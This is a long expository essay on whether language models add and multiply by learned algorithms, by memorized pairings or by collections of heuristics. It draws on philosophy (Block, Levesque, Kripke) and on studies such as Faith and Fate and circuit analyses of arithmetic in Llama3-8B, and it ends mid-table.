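# Whether language models learn algorithms or input-output pairings: evidence from symbolic tasks

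## What separates an algorithm from a table of answers

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, which developers train on text to predict how a text continues. The trained network can also add numbers, sort lists and solve puzzles. These are symbolic tasks, which involve strings of symbols and have correct answers fixed by exact rules. Multiplication is a symbolic task, and so is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Many other symbolic tasks come from dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by combining the solutions of smaller, overlapping ones.

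Exact rules make it easy to check whether an answer is right, but they don't show how the model got it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) ask whether language models do arithmetic with robust algorithms, like the column addition children learn, or recall sums from their training data. An algorithm extends to problems that nobody has written down before, while recalled answers help only with problems close to the recalled ones. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) ties the broader question, whether models reason or only produce text that looks like reasoning, to what people can trust AI to do and how closely they need to supervise it.

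### One sum, three ways

An addition table can give the answer to 347 + 285 by lookup. For whole numbers from 0 to 999, the table has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 entries, one for each ordered pair, and the entry in row 347 and column 285 is 632. Each entry is an input-output pairing, a stored link from a particular problem, or a fragment of one, to its answer. Lookup performs no arithmetic on the digits, and the table has no answers for numbers outside its range. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that runs to 12 × 12 and cannot supply 13 × 12.

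To add 347 and 285 by the column method, you start at the right. 7 + 5 is 12, so you write 2 and carry 1. Then 4 + 8 + 1 is 13, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then 3 + 2 + 1 is 6, which gives 632. You need to know 200 cases (10 × 10 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry) and a loop. In the loop, you move one column left and repeat until the digits run out, then write down any carry left over. This method is an algorithm, a finite procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind, including inputs never seen before. A computation graph is a diagram of one run of an algorithm. Each node is an intermediate value, and arrows show which values it came from. In this example, 7 and 5 have arrows to 12, and 4, 8 and the carry from 12 have arrows to 13.

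It is also possible to add 347 and 285 without carrying or looking up a stored entry for this sum. Numbers ending in 7 and 5 have a sum ending in 2. Suppose that the rough sizes of 347 and 285 also place the answer between 628 and 637. These two rules are heuristics, which are narrow rules that apply to some inputs and favour some answers, but aren't right for every input. The first leaves 200 candidates among the possible sums, and the second leaves ten. Together they leave only 632, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 2. The method's weakness is that the range must be correct to within ten however large the numbers are. A decent estimate achieves this for three-digit numbers, but for nine-digit numbers it takes nearly the whole calculation.

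For 20-digit numbers, the table needs about 10⁴⁰ entries. The column method needs the same 200 cases and the same loop, which runs 20 times instead of three.

The column method contains a small table, so a method can use some lookup and still be an algorithm. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque considered cases between an algorithm and a table of answers. He imagined a person who cannot add, shut in a room with a book of instructions for summing lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. One book has a 10 × 10 table of digit sums and four short procedures. Another handles digits two at a time with a 100 × 100 table, which amounts to adding in base 100. A third uses a device that holds the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a loop that works down the list. Levesque counts all of these as addition, since each breaks the problem into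 parts and is easy to adapt to longer lists. In his view, a person who only ever looked up the sum of two ten-digit numbers in a single step would not be adding, even if they had memorized every entry. Scott Aaronson reaches a similar idea in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) by considering what "know" means. He suggests that asking whether somebody knows the rules of bridge means asking whether they have an internal algorithm for answering a large and possibly unbounded set of questions in reasonable time.

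### How a language model produces an answer

A model processes text as tokens, chunks from a fixed vocabulary that may be words, parts of words, single digits or short numbers. How numbers are split into tokens matters for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues point out that in Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion weights (adjustable numbers, also called parameters), each whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token. The model therefore receives "347 + 285 =" as four tokens and can complete it with one more.

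In training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. Next-token training repeats this over a huge body of text. It does not require the network to learn a procedure. If "347 + 285 = 632" occurs in the text, the network can improve its predictions of the answer equally well by storing that pairing or by learning a working column method. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples that developers have chosen for a purpose, such as a file of worked sums.

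A forward pass is one run of the network from the text so far to the next token, with no written working. The text goes through a fixed number of layers, 32 in Llama3-8B, which limits how many steps can follow one another within a pass. A loop that needs one layer per column would run out of layers on a long enough number, although methods that handle many columns at once would work on longer numbers. Order is also a difficulty, because the column method finds the leading digit last, while a model that writes its answer digit by digit has to produce that digit first. In 347 + 255 = 602, the leading 6 depends on a carry from the tens, which carry only because the units do.

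A model can ease both problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the text serves as working memory and longer problems can have more passes. When training fixes the format of the steps, researchers call them a scratchpad. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, such as giving a correct final answer.

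### Three places where an algorithm could be

A model's weights could implement an algorithm for addition within a single forward pass. The layers would then have to carry digits, or do something equivalent, between reading "347 + 285 =" and producing 632.

The algorithm could also be in the written steps. A model that writes "7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1" and continues this way is following the column method in its text, and each forward pass only has to get one of the 200 small cases right. The model may well recall those cases from memory, as most people do, and still follow an algorithm in the text. A model that reads long numbers in blocks of three digits could likewise add in base 1,000, using a stored table of block sums and repeating the same steps in the text for each pair of blocks. The written steps count as the algorithm only if they actually produce the answer, which has to be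 tested separately.

The algorithm could also be in code that the model writes when asked for a sum, leaving the calculation to a computer. Such a program may be only a line or two long, but it works for numbers of any length that the machine can hold. This is true even if the model copied the program word for word from its training text, because it recalled a procedure. Success of this kind is evidence about the model's ability to choose and write programs, but it provides little evidence about how the same model adds without them.

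The question "Does the model have an algorithm for addition?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where. Much of the disagreement in later sections arises when people use evidence about one place to assess claims about another.

### What a complete table would cost

The size of the table can be compared with the size of a real network. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on uniformly random data. Such data contain no rule to discover, so a model must have stored whatever it can reproduce. Storage in GPT-type models levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) draws a range of 2 to 4 bits from two earlier studies, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in another family of networks.

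At 3.6 bits per weight, we can easily calculate how many weights a model would need to store every sum. If an entry's position in the table identifies the problem, the table only has to hold the answers. The sum of two three-digit numbers then takes about 11 bits, and sums of longer numbers take a few more.

| Digits in each number (up to) | Ordered pairs | Weights needed to store every sum | Digit-and-carry cases in the column method |
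|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 3 million | 200 |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 million | 200 |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 49 billion | 200 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 5.8 trillion | 200 |
| 20 | 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10⁴¹ | 200 |

An eight-billion-weight model could hold every three-digit sum in less than a thousandth of its weights, so storage alone cannot rule out a table for 347 + 285. Each extra digit multiplies the number of pairs by a hundred, and at five digits a complete table no longer fits in such a model at any capacity from 0.8 to 4 bits per weight. A partial table helps little, since ten billion stored sums would cover only one 20-digit problem in 10³⁰. A model that reliably solves random 20-digit sums is therefore doing something other than looking up whole sums.

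Sums have regularities that random data lack, so a network could store them in less space by exploiting those regularities, but it would then have learned at least part of a rule. Limited space may even push training toward learning rules. Morris and colleagues observed that models memorized until their capacity was full, and that memorization of individual examples declined only after that, as the models began to generalize.

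### Why right answers never settle the matter

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation for an hour by lookup alone. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so Block imagines programmers listing all the strings in which one party's contributions make sense. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence of that string. It repeats the search after each further remark, matching the whole conversation so far. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

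The same holds for addition, where there is less room for dispute about what counts as a sensible answer. The million-entry table and the column method give the same sum for every pair of numbers up to 999, so we can't tell them apart by their answers within that range.

A standard objection to Block's machine is that it could not exist. Block foresaw this, and estimated that there are around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings in an hour's conversation. He replied that the machine need only be logically possible, because his target was a claim about the concept of intelligence. Levesque finds this appeal to what is "possible in principle" empty. A book listing the sums of all lists of twenty ten-digit numbers would have 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, while the book with the 10 × 10 table is only as long as a pamphlet. Stuart Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests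 of intelligence* (2015) reports a calculation, based on physical limits on storage and communication, that a memorizing machine could pass a conversational test of a few seconds at most.

Levesque has the stronger argument for a network with a known number of weights, because the question is how much that network can store. His next step is less secure. He argues that without lookup, the only option left is to break the numbers into parts, work on the parts and combine the results, which is addition. This follows only if the system's answers are right across the whole range. A system that is often right, or right only on shorter problems, might use stored fragments and heuristics. Block mentioned such a hybrid, a smaller set of stored conversations plus a "bag of tricks", as a way to match the imperfect performance of ordinary people.

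A different argument does not depend on size at all. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagined a sceptic who asks what makes it true that a person has always meant addition by "plus". Suppose that the person has never added numbers as large as 57. The sceptic proposes that "plus" has all along meant another function, quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* writes out as follows:

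x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5.

Every sum the person has done fits quus as well as plus. If the sceptic is right, the correct answer to 68 + 57 is 5. Testing 68 + 57 and getting 125 rules out this version of quus, but the sceptic can move the threshold beyond the largest number tested, or beyond the largest the person could ever handle. Kripke was concerned with meaning, and he presented the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", without endorsing it as his own. Its observation that any finite list of answers fits infinitely many functions also applies to machines.

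David Lewis answered that addition is a more natural function than quaddition, because adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big and quadding means doing something different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes him as calling quaddition "worse by a disjunction". It also reports an objection from Paul Boghossian, who sees no obvious sense of "natural" that covers both properties in the world and mathematical functions.

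Lewis's reply justifies dismissing a threshold that nothing explains, but in language models something often does explain it. A table that stops at 999 is a quus-like function with its threshold at 999, and a set of heuristics tuned to short sums may fail at some length beyond those in the training data. A quus-like function is therefore an ordinary hypothesis about a trained network, even though it would be absurd about a person who has learned to add.

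### What can still tell the hypotheses apart

Besides storage requirements, performance on problems of a new size can help distinguish an algorithm from a table. Test problems are in distribution if they match the training problems in kind and size, and out of distribution if they do not. Success on problems longer than any seen in training is called length generalization. A model that has fully learned a column method should show a great deal of it, whereas a table would produce none. A collapse, in which accuracy falls to near zero once problems pass a certain size, is harder to interpret, because it can also happen when a model runs out of layers or makes an error somewhere in a long calculation. *Representation in large language models* cautions that even success on new inputs is suggestive evidence rather than proof.

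Changing the symbols keeps the size of the problem fixed. If the digits 2 and 3 swap meanings, "2" stands for three and "3" for two. The old sum is then written 247 + 385, and anyone who applies the rule with the new meanings gets the correct answer, 623. Recalling the familiar sum gives 632, which is also the answer to 247 + 385 in ordinary notation.

Errors are also evidence of the method used. A person adding 347 and 285 in columns gets 622 instead of 632 if they forget the carry from the units, and 532 if they forget the carry from the tens. A heuristic system that gets the last digit right but estimates the range ten too low or too high gives 622 or 642. Since both methods can produce 622, that answer alone can't distinguish them, and researchers need the distribution of errors over many problems.

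The remaining option is to look inside the model for a circuit, the subset of a network's parts that accounts for its behaviour on a task. To find one, researchers use causal intervention, which means changing a model's internal activity, or its written steps, and seeing whether the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, ran a model on "226 − 68 =" while replacing one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 drops, or that of 38 rises, the component matters to the calculation.

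In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) show that such tests can reveal differences between networks with equal scores. They trained small networks to complete three-token patterns of the form ABA or ABB. In some runs each token always played the same role, A or B, so a network could succeed by remembering each token's role. These networks scored near the ceiling on ordinary test problems, as did networks whose tokens had played both roles. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks trained with fixed roles and a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed, though those with larger vocabularies coped. They also swapped the networks' internal codes for "A" and "B". This switched the output to the opposite rule's answer in 98% of trials in networks trained without fixed roles, but almost never in networks trained with fully fixed roles.

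Even evidence about a machine's internal workings would not persuade Kripke's sceptic, since those workings are also finite and can be interpreted as computing a different function. But researchers do not have to rule out every conceivable function. They only have to decide between a few definite hypotheses that make different predictions.

### Four views

One view is that models match patterns seen in training, so they succeed when a problem, or its pieces, resembles cases they have stored. Part II of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) surveys the evidence and rejects, with qualifications, the strong form of this view, in which models are only approximate lookup tables.

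Another view is that models combine many narrow rules of thumb, none sufficient alone. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models do this for short sums.

A third view is that at least some networks learn real algorithms after enough training. The best-known example is a network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the network first memorized answers, then learned a general method, and finally lost what it had memorized.

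The last view is that models have learned the procedure but make slips when applying it. A slip is an error in a step of a procedure that the model can otherwise follow, and step accuracy is the probability that the model performs one such step correctly. On this view, a model that answers 622 to 347 + 285 may be able to carry digits but have failed to do so this time.

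## The case that models match patterns seen in training

A table of whole problems and their answers would soon be too large for any model to store, so the serious version of the pattern-matching view is that models memorize fragments of solutions. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that models solve many-step problems by recalling pieces of worked calculations and stringing them together, without learning the general rule for combining them. Such a model would do well only on new problems that break into familiar pieces.

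They tested this in early 2023, mainly on OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, using multiplication, Einstein's puzzle and a dynamic programming task. In Einstein's puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and other details, such as who owns which pet. In the dynamic programming task, the solver picks numbers from a row of whole numbers to get the largest possible sum without picking two neighbours. For 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the answer is 3 and 5.

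### How a multiplication becomes a graph

Dziri and colleagues wrote each problem as a computation graph, in which each number in the calculation is a node. In their example, 7 × 49, the inputs are the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which splits into a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carried 6 gives 34, and writing 34 in front of the 3 gives 343.

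The depth of a graph is the number of steps on its longest path. In the graph for 7 × 49, that path is 9 → 63 → 6 → 34 → 343, so the depth is four. Width is meant to capture how many values a solver has to keep track of at once. Dziri and colleagues find it by calculating every node's shortest distance from an input and looking for the most common distance. In the same graph, no more than three of the nine nodes share a distance. A product of two three-digit numbers needs nine one-digit multiplications, in three rows that each have their own carries, so its graph is deeper and wider.

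### Near perfect inside the training range, lost outside it

Without extra training, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 55% of the time. Accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew toward five digits.

The models might have had too little training in multiplication, so Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products. These made up four fifths of all products of numbers up to three digits by three, or four digits by two, and the rest were split equally between validation and testing. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on the test products within this range, and its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The test products were not in the fine-tuning data, so GPT-3 was probably doing more than looking up whole answers. But the data covered most of the range and included close neighbours of every test product.

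They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on scratchpads that spelled out each step of long multiplication in sentences, such as multiplying 9 by 5, writing down the 5 and carrying the 4. These examples went up to three digits by two. GPT-3 was again almost perfect within that range and failed entirely outside it. This is stronger evidence against a learned procedure than the result without scratchpads, because multiplying larger numbers just takes more steps of the same kinds. The result was similar on the dynamic programming task when they trained GPT-3 on rows of up to five numbers and tested it on rows of six to ten.

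Grokking is late generalization of the kind seen in the modular addition network. To look for it, Dziri and colleagues extended training without scratchpads to 420,000 steps, or 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000. They trained the version with scratchpads for 30,000 steps. Neither run improved accuracy on larger multiplication problems. The researchers suggest that the task may be too hard for grokking to appear, but they could not afford to test longer training.

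They also considered whether GPT-3's failures came from the way it splits numbers into tokens. They trained an older network, GPT2-XL, from scratch on 90 million products of up to four digits by four, with one token for each digit. It could not solve even three-digit by three-digit test problems, so tokenization is not the whole explanation. But this result also gives little support to the pattern-matching view, because the network failed on problems of a size it had trained on, where stored patterns should have been most useful.

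All this is good evidence that GPT-3 did not learn a method that works at any length, but it is weaker evidence of what GPT-3 learned instead.

### Guessing the ends of an answer

Models often got some digits right in answers that were wrong overall. Dziri and colleagues explain this with relative information gain, a measure of how far some input digits X reduce the uncertainty about an output digit Y:

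RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the output digit, which is its uncertainty in bits. Entropy is zero when the digit is certain and about 3.3 when all ten digits are equally likely. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left once X is known. The ratio is therefore 0 if knowing X is no help and 1 if X settles the answer. For two five-digit numbers, the values are:

| Known input digits | Output digit | Relative information gain |
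|---|---|---|
| Last digit of one number | Last | 0.223 |
| Last digits of both numbers | Last | 1.000 |
| First digit of one number | First | 0.199 |
| First digits of both numbers | First | 0.793 |
| Last digits of both numbers | Second to last | 0.101 |
| First digits of both numbers | Second | 0.088 |

The product 347 × 285 = 98,895 must end in 5 because 7 × 5 is 35, whatever the other digits are. A number in the 300s times a number in the 200s lies between 60,000 and 119,301. Dziri and colleagues pad products to their full possible length, which makes this one 098,895, so the first digit can only be 0 or 1. The digits in between depend on much more of the calculation.

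The values hardly change between three-digit and five-digit numbers. A model could therefore still get the first and last digits right at sizes where almost all of its complete answers are wrong. GPT-4 roughly fit this pattern, doing much better on the first and last digits, and on the number of trailing zeros, than on whole products. In the dynamic programming task, the formula ranks the choice about the first number in the row as the easiest to predict, and the models got that choice right most often, or close to it.

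However, information gain only roughly predicts how easy a task is for a model. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a finding by Gambardella and colleagues that models could identify the first digit of an answer but not the last. Two input digits completely determine the last digit, so by the formula it should be easier, but a model may not learn a rule just because the rule is short.

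### Have correct answers been seen in pieces?

The most direct test of the fragment hypothesis compares a model's working with its training data. Dziri and colleagues defined a fragment as a node in a graph together with everything that feeds into it. In 7 × 49, the fragment for the carried 6 consists of 7, 9, 63 and 6. The researchers counted how often each fragment occurred in the graphs of the training problems, then compared the counts for test problems that the model got right and wrong. At a given depth, the fragments in correctly solved problems were significantly more common in training, for both multiplication and dynamic programming. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the model may produce correct answers by pattern matching rather than general reasoning.

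This correlation has at least two other possible explanations. One is that common fragments may also be easier. In a training set that contains nearly every product of a given size, a fragment that uses two particular digits occurs in about a hundred times as many problems as one that uses four, and it leaves fewer chances for error. A model that had learned long multiplication but sometimes made mistakes would then do best on problems made of common fragments. Comparing fragments of equal depth removes some of this difference in difficulty, but the fragments can still differ in width and in how many carries they need.

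The other comes from the definition of the test, which applies the count to the graph the model wrote. Suppose the model writes 7 × 9 = 65. No correct training example contains that step, so the fragment has a count of zero, and so does every later fragment that depends on it. Wrong answers usually contain more mistaken steps than right ones, so their fragments would look rare in training even if frequency had no influence on the model.

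A better experiment would change the frequency of fragments and hold their difficulty fixed. Researchers could train several copies of a network, remove or repeat a different random set of equally hard fragments for each copy, and check whether each copy makes more errors on the fragments it saw less often or not at all. *Faith and Fate* does not include such an experiment.

### Wrong working and right answers

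Dziri and colleagues also sorted the steps in each scratchpad into four categories. A node is fully correct if its value, its calculation and everything before it are right. The remaining categories are kinds of error, which 7 × 49 can illustrate:

- In a local error, the inputs are right and the calculation is wrong, as in 7 × 9 = 65.
- In a propagation error, the calculation is right but an input is wrong. A model that has written 65 and correctly splits it into 6 and 5 has made a propagation error at the 5.
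- In a restoration error, the value is right although the calculation is wrong. A model that has wrongly carried 7 and then writes 28 + 7 = 34 has restored the correct value with a false sum.

GPT-4, given a few examples in its prompt, and the fine-tuned GPT-3 got almost every node near the inputs fully correct, but the share fell toward zero deeper in the graph. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. Dziri and colleagues read this as a sign that models have memorized single steps but can't compose them. A model that knew the procedure but occasionally slipped would produce the same pattern, because one early local error causes propagation errors at many later nodes. Dziri and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that small error rates per step make accuracy fall exponentially as problems grow.

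Restoration errors are harder to explain as slips. They were common in dynamic programming and in the puzzles, where models reached correct values through calculations that don't produce them. Multiplication had few of them but showed a related result. When the fine-tuned GPT-3 multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size not included in its scratchpad training, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suggest that many of these products had appeared in the model's original training text, with their answers but without working.

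The figure covers only correct answers, and the model gave few of those at sizes outside its training range. The scoring also counts any node that does not appear in the reference graph as wrong, so a valid step that the reference method doesn't use would count as an error. Even if all the errors were real, they would show only that the answer did not follow from the written steps. Dziri and colleagues propose that the model recalled the answer, but it could also have worked the answer out in its layers by some other route. They did not search the original training text for these products, and they had no access to the model's internal activity.

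### Shortcuts that use a few digits

Deng, Li and colleagues made this view more precise in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026). Their basic unit is the subgroup, a mapping from a few input digits to one output digit. They define a subgroup's quality as the share of problems in which it gives the right digit when every other input digit is replaced by zero.

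In 48 × 39 = 1,872, multiplying only the 8 and the 9 gives 72, which has the correct last digit. This works for every pair of numbers because the other digits contribute only multiples of ten, so the quality of this subgroup is 1. The tens digit is much harder. The 8 and the 3 give 8 × 30 = 240, with a 4 in the tens place, and the 4 and the 9 give 40 × 9 = 360, with a 6. The correct digit is 7, and finding it takes both of those products and the carry from 72. For the first digit, 40 × 30 = 1,200 gives the correct 1, though in other problems a carry from the lower places changes the first digit.

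Deng and colleagues predict that a network first learns subgroups that use few digits and have high quality. It should therefore learn the first and last digits of a product early and the middle digits last, as it begins to use more of the input. They fine-tuned two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, to multiply numbers of three to five digits without writing out intermediate steps. Accuracy was above 95% for the first and last digits and fell to about 10% in the middle, no better than guessing. Accuracy followed this U-shape in both models and with training sets of 6,480 to 64,800 examples.

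There are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so the networks' training covered almost none of the products they could be tested on. Their success on the first and last digits came from rules that apply to new numbers, but they had no way to get the digits in between. The rule for the last digit is exact for numbers of any length and needs only a table of 100 digit pairs.

A U-shape in accuracy doesn't by itself rule out a half-learned algorithm. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) gives a formula in which each column of a product adds up the products of every pair of digits whose positions sum to that column, plus a carry. With three-digit numbers, the columns have one, two, three, two and one pairs. The middle columns take more work, so anybody doing long multiplication would make more mistakes there. The evidence for shortcuts is the network's 95% accuracy on the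 first digit. Long multiplication reaches that digit last, after all the carries, so a network using it would have trouble being that accurate with its middle columns at chance. An estimate of the product's size better explains the accuracy on the first digit.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether models use partial products, the smaller products that standard methods add together. After training on two-digit multiplication, the models were 10 to 18 percentage points better at giving the partial products of three different methods. But after training on partial products, their multiplication accuracy fell by 0.2 to 20.3 points, across both models and all the methods tried. The researchers concluded that the models don't calculate with partial products. This evidence isn't decisive, because the experiment measures how training on one task affects performance on the other. A network could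 use partial products internally and still lose accuracy after further training on a different kind of question. Causal interventions on its activity would be a better test.

Even in this study, writing out the steps raised accuracy on two-digit products from 73.12% with no working to 86.32% with standard multiplication and 98.31% with Egyptian multiplication, which works by repeated doubling. Deng and colleagues attribute the gains to the simplicity of each step, which makes it an easier mapping to learn. This explanation is compatible with the written text following an algorithm.

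The small Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, seem to have learned something about numbers as well as about symbols. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (October 2026) gave 16,991 multiplications to several small models, including these. When the Qwen models got a digit wrong in the lower columns, they mostly kept the right parity, replacing an even digit with another even digit or an odd digit with another odd one. If digits were arbitrary labels to the models, a 6 would be no more likely to turn into an 8 than into a 7. Errors in the higher columns were more often off by one, as if from a bad carry.

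### Frequency or difficulty

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) allows a rough comparison of how much familiarity and difficulty matter. Sato tested seven Qwen2.5 models, with half a billion to 72 billion weights, on every product up to 99 × 99, and counted how often each product appears in C4, a large collection of web text. The correlation between that count and a correct answer fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest. The share of errors that missed by a multiple of ten, up to 100, rose from 58% to 90%, and carries became a better predictor of failure. Sato interprets this as a shift from memorization to algorithms as models grow.

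The shift is probably smaller than the correlations suggest. The largest model got 1.4% of the products wrong. With so few errors, the correlation could not exceed about 0.2 even if the mistakes fell exactly on the rarest products (assuming no ties in frequency). For the smallest model, which got 45% wrong, the limit is about 0.86. As a share of these limits, the correlation falls from roughly 31% to 18%. C4 is also only a stand-in for the text that the Qwen models trained on. And an error that is a multiple of ten means that the last digit was right, which can be found from a subgroup of two digits without any long multiplication.

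Difficulty alone predicts accuracy fairly well. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) scores a problem by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits. The score is 36 for two three-digit numbers without zeros and 12 for 400 × 300. Across models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Qwen family, this score explained more than half of the variation in accuracy, which was often close to zero for scores above 100. But difficulty and familiarity are confounded, because longer products are harder and any particular long product is rarer in training text, while round numbers are both easy and common. A score based on difficulty therefore reflects some of the effect of familiarity, just as the fragment counts in *Faith and Fate* reflect some of the effect of difficulty.

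### Multiplication in the models of 2025 and 2026

The models in *Faith and Fate* are more than three years old, and its findings have held up better for direct answers than for answers with written steps. Sato told GPT-5.2 to reply with only a whole number. It got every product right up to 126 × 126 and made its first mistake on 127 × 82, answering 10,314 instead of 10,414. The wrong digit is the middle one of five, where Deng and colleagues would expect it, though this is a single case. There are 15,876 products in the range without errors, few enough for a large model to store, so getting them all right does not show whether GPT-5.2 recalls or calculates them.

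In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models that wrote little or no reasoning were excellent at addition but very poor at multiplication, where none scored above 60% on a measure of how much of an answer is right before its first wrong digit. Performance improved only when models could reason at length, and a single calculation then took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens. The researchers told the models not to use calculators, but could not check whether the commercial ones used them.

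Small networks trained to answer directly also struggle with multiplication. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, networks with two to twelve layers stayed below 1% accuracy at multiplying two four-digit numbers after standard fine-tuning. Researchers have since found a training method that works.

When they can write out their working, the best models of 2026 score far above GPT-4's 59%. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal web benchmark, tests each model on seven products, five times each, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. In May 2025, no model had been credited with the hardest product, but a rounding error had made its answer key wrong, so the improvement on that product is uncertain. The test also uses runs of consecutive digits,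 which are more likely than random numbers to appear in training text with their products. Random nine-digit numbers would make a much better test.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, dispute the explanation in *Faith and Fate*. They tested three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, on eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and dynamic programming. In most cases, they matched the decline in accuracy well with a formula based on the build-up of small internal errors, without assuming that the models lack the procedure. But they also report some evidence that models use inconsistent algorithms for tasks like arithmetic.

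Later results have most weakened the claim that training on written steps cannot produce a method that extends to larger problems. GPT-3's failure after one course of fine-tuning was not strong evidence about every later model. But the newer successes are weaker evidence against the fragment hypothesis than they may seem. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues knew which products were outside the training range because they had built the fine-tuning set. Nobody outside the company that trained GPT-5.5 knows this about its training data, which may include worked multiplications of nine digits or more. The model cannot store every answer, but it may well have stored the one-digit products and the usual order of the steps. If it can combine these fragments correctly for any numbers, they are the parts of an algorithm, but if it can combine them only in arrangements close to those in its training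 data, Dziri and colleagues are still right about how it works.

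## The case that models combine many narrow rules of thumb

Each subgroup that Deng and colleagues describe uses a few digits to predict one digit of a product. A model might also use rules about a number's size or its remainder after division. By combining many such rules, it could do arithmetic without storing whole sums or following one procedure. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a "bag of heuristics". They looked for one in four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

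The problems had the form "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. Each answer was a single token, so a model had to finish the calculation in one forward pass. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of whole-number divisions. Pythia-6.9B got only 30% of additions right, and GPT-J got 23%.

### Finding the circuit

Each layer of these models has attention heads and neurons. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another. Each neuron computes a number, called its activity, from the information at one position, and adds a fixed pattern to that information in proportion to its activity.

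To find the parts that matter, the researchers swapped activity between problems such as 226 − 68 and 21 + 17, and scored each part by how far the swap shifted the probabilities of the two answers, r = 158 and r′ = 38. If P is a probability before the replacement and P* the same probability after it, the part's effect is:

Effect = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

If the replacement lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05, the effect is ½ × (4 + 2) = 3. A part that plays no role has an effect of zero.

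In Llama3-8B, addition, subtraction and division needed only six attention heads each, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads had the same roles in all four operations. One copied the first number, another the operator and the third the second number to the final position, where the model produces its answer. Neurons in the middle and late layers then turned the copied information into an answer.

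The researchers tested this circuit by replacing the activity of everything outside it with its average over many arithmetic problems. Faithfulness, the share of the model's normal performance that remains after this replacement, was 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction, 0.90 for multiplication and 0.96 for division. The circuit needed only about 1% of the neurons in each middle and late layer to reach high faithfulness, so the rest of the analysis covers the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 for each operation.

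### What the neurons respond to

For each of these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues drew a grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other, and marked how active the neuron was on each problem. Many grids had visible stripes or bands. The researchers defined five kinds of heuristic from such patterns:

| Kind | When it applies | A neuron of this kind in Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
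| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Addition: results from 240 to 270 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | Subtraction: results divisible by 8 |
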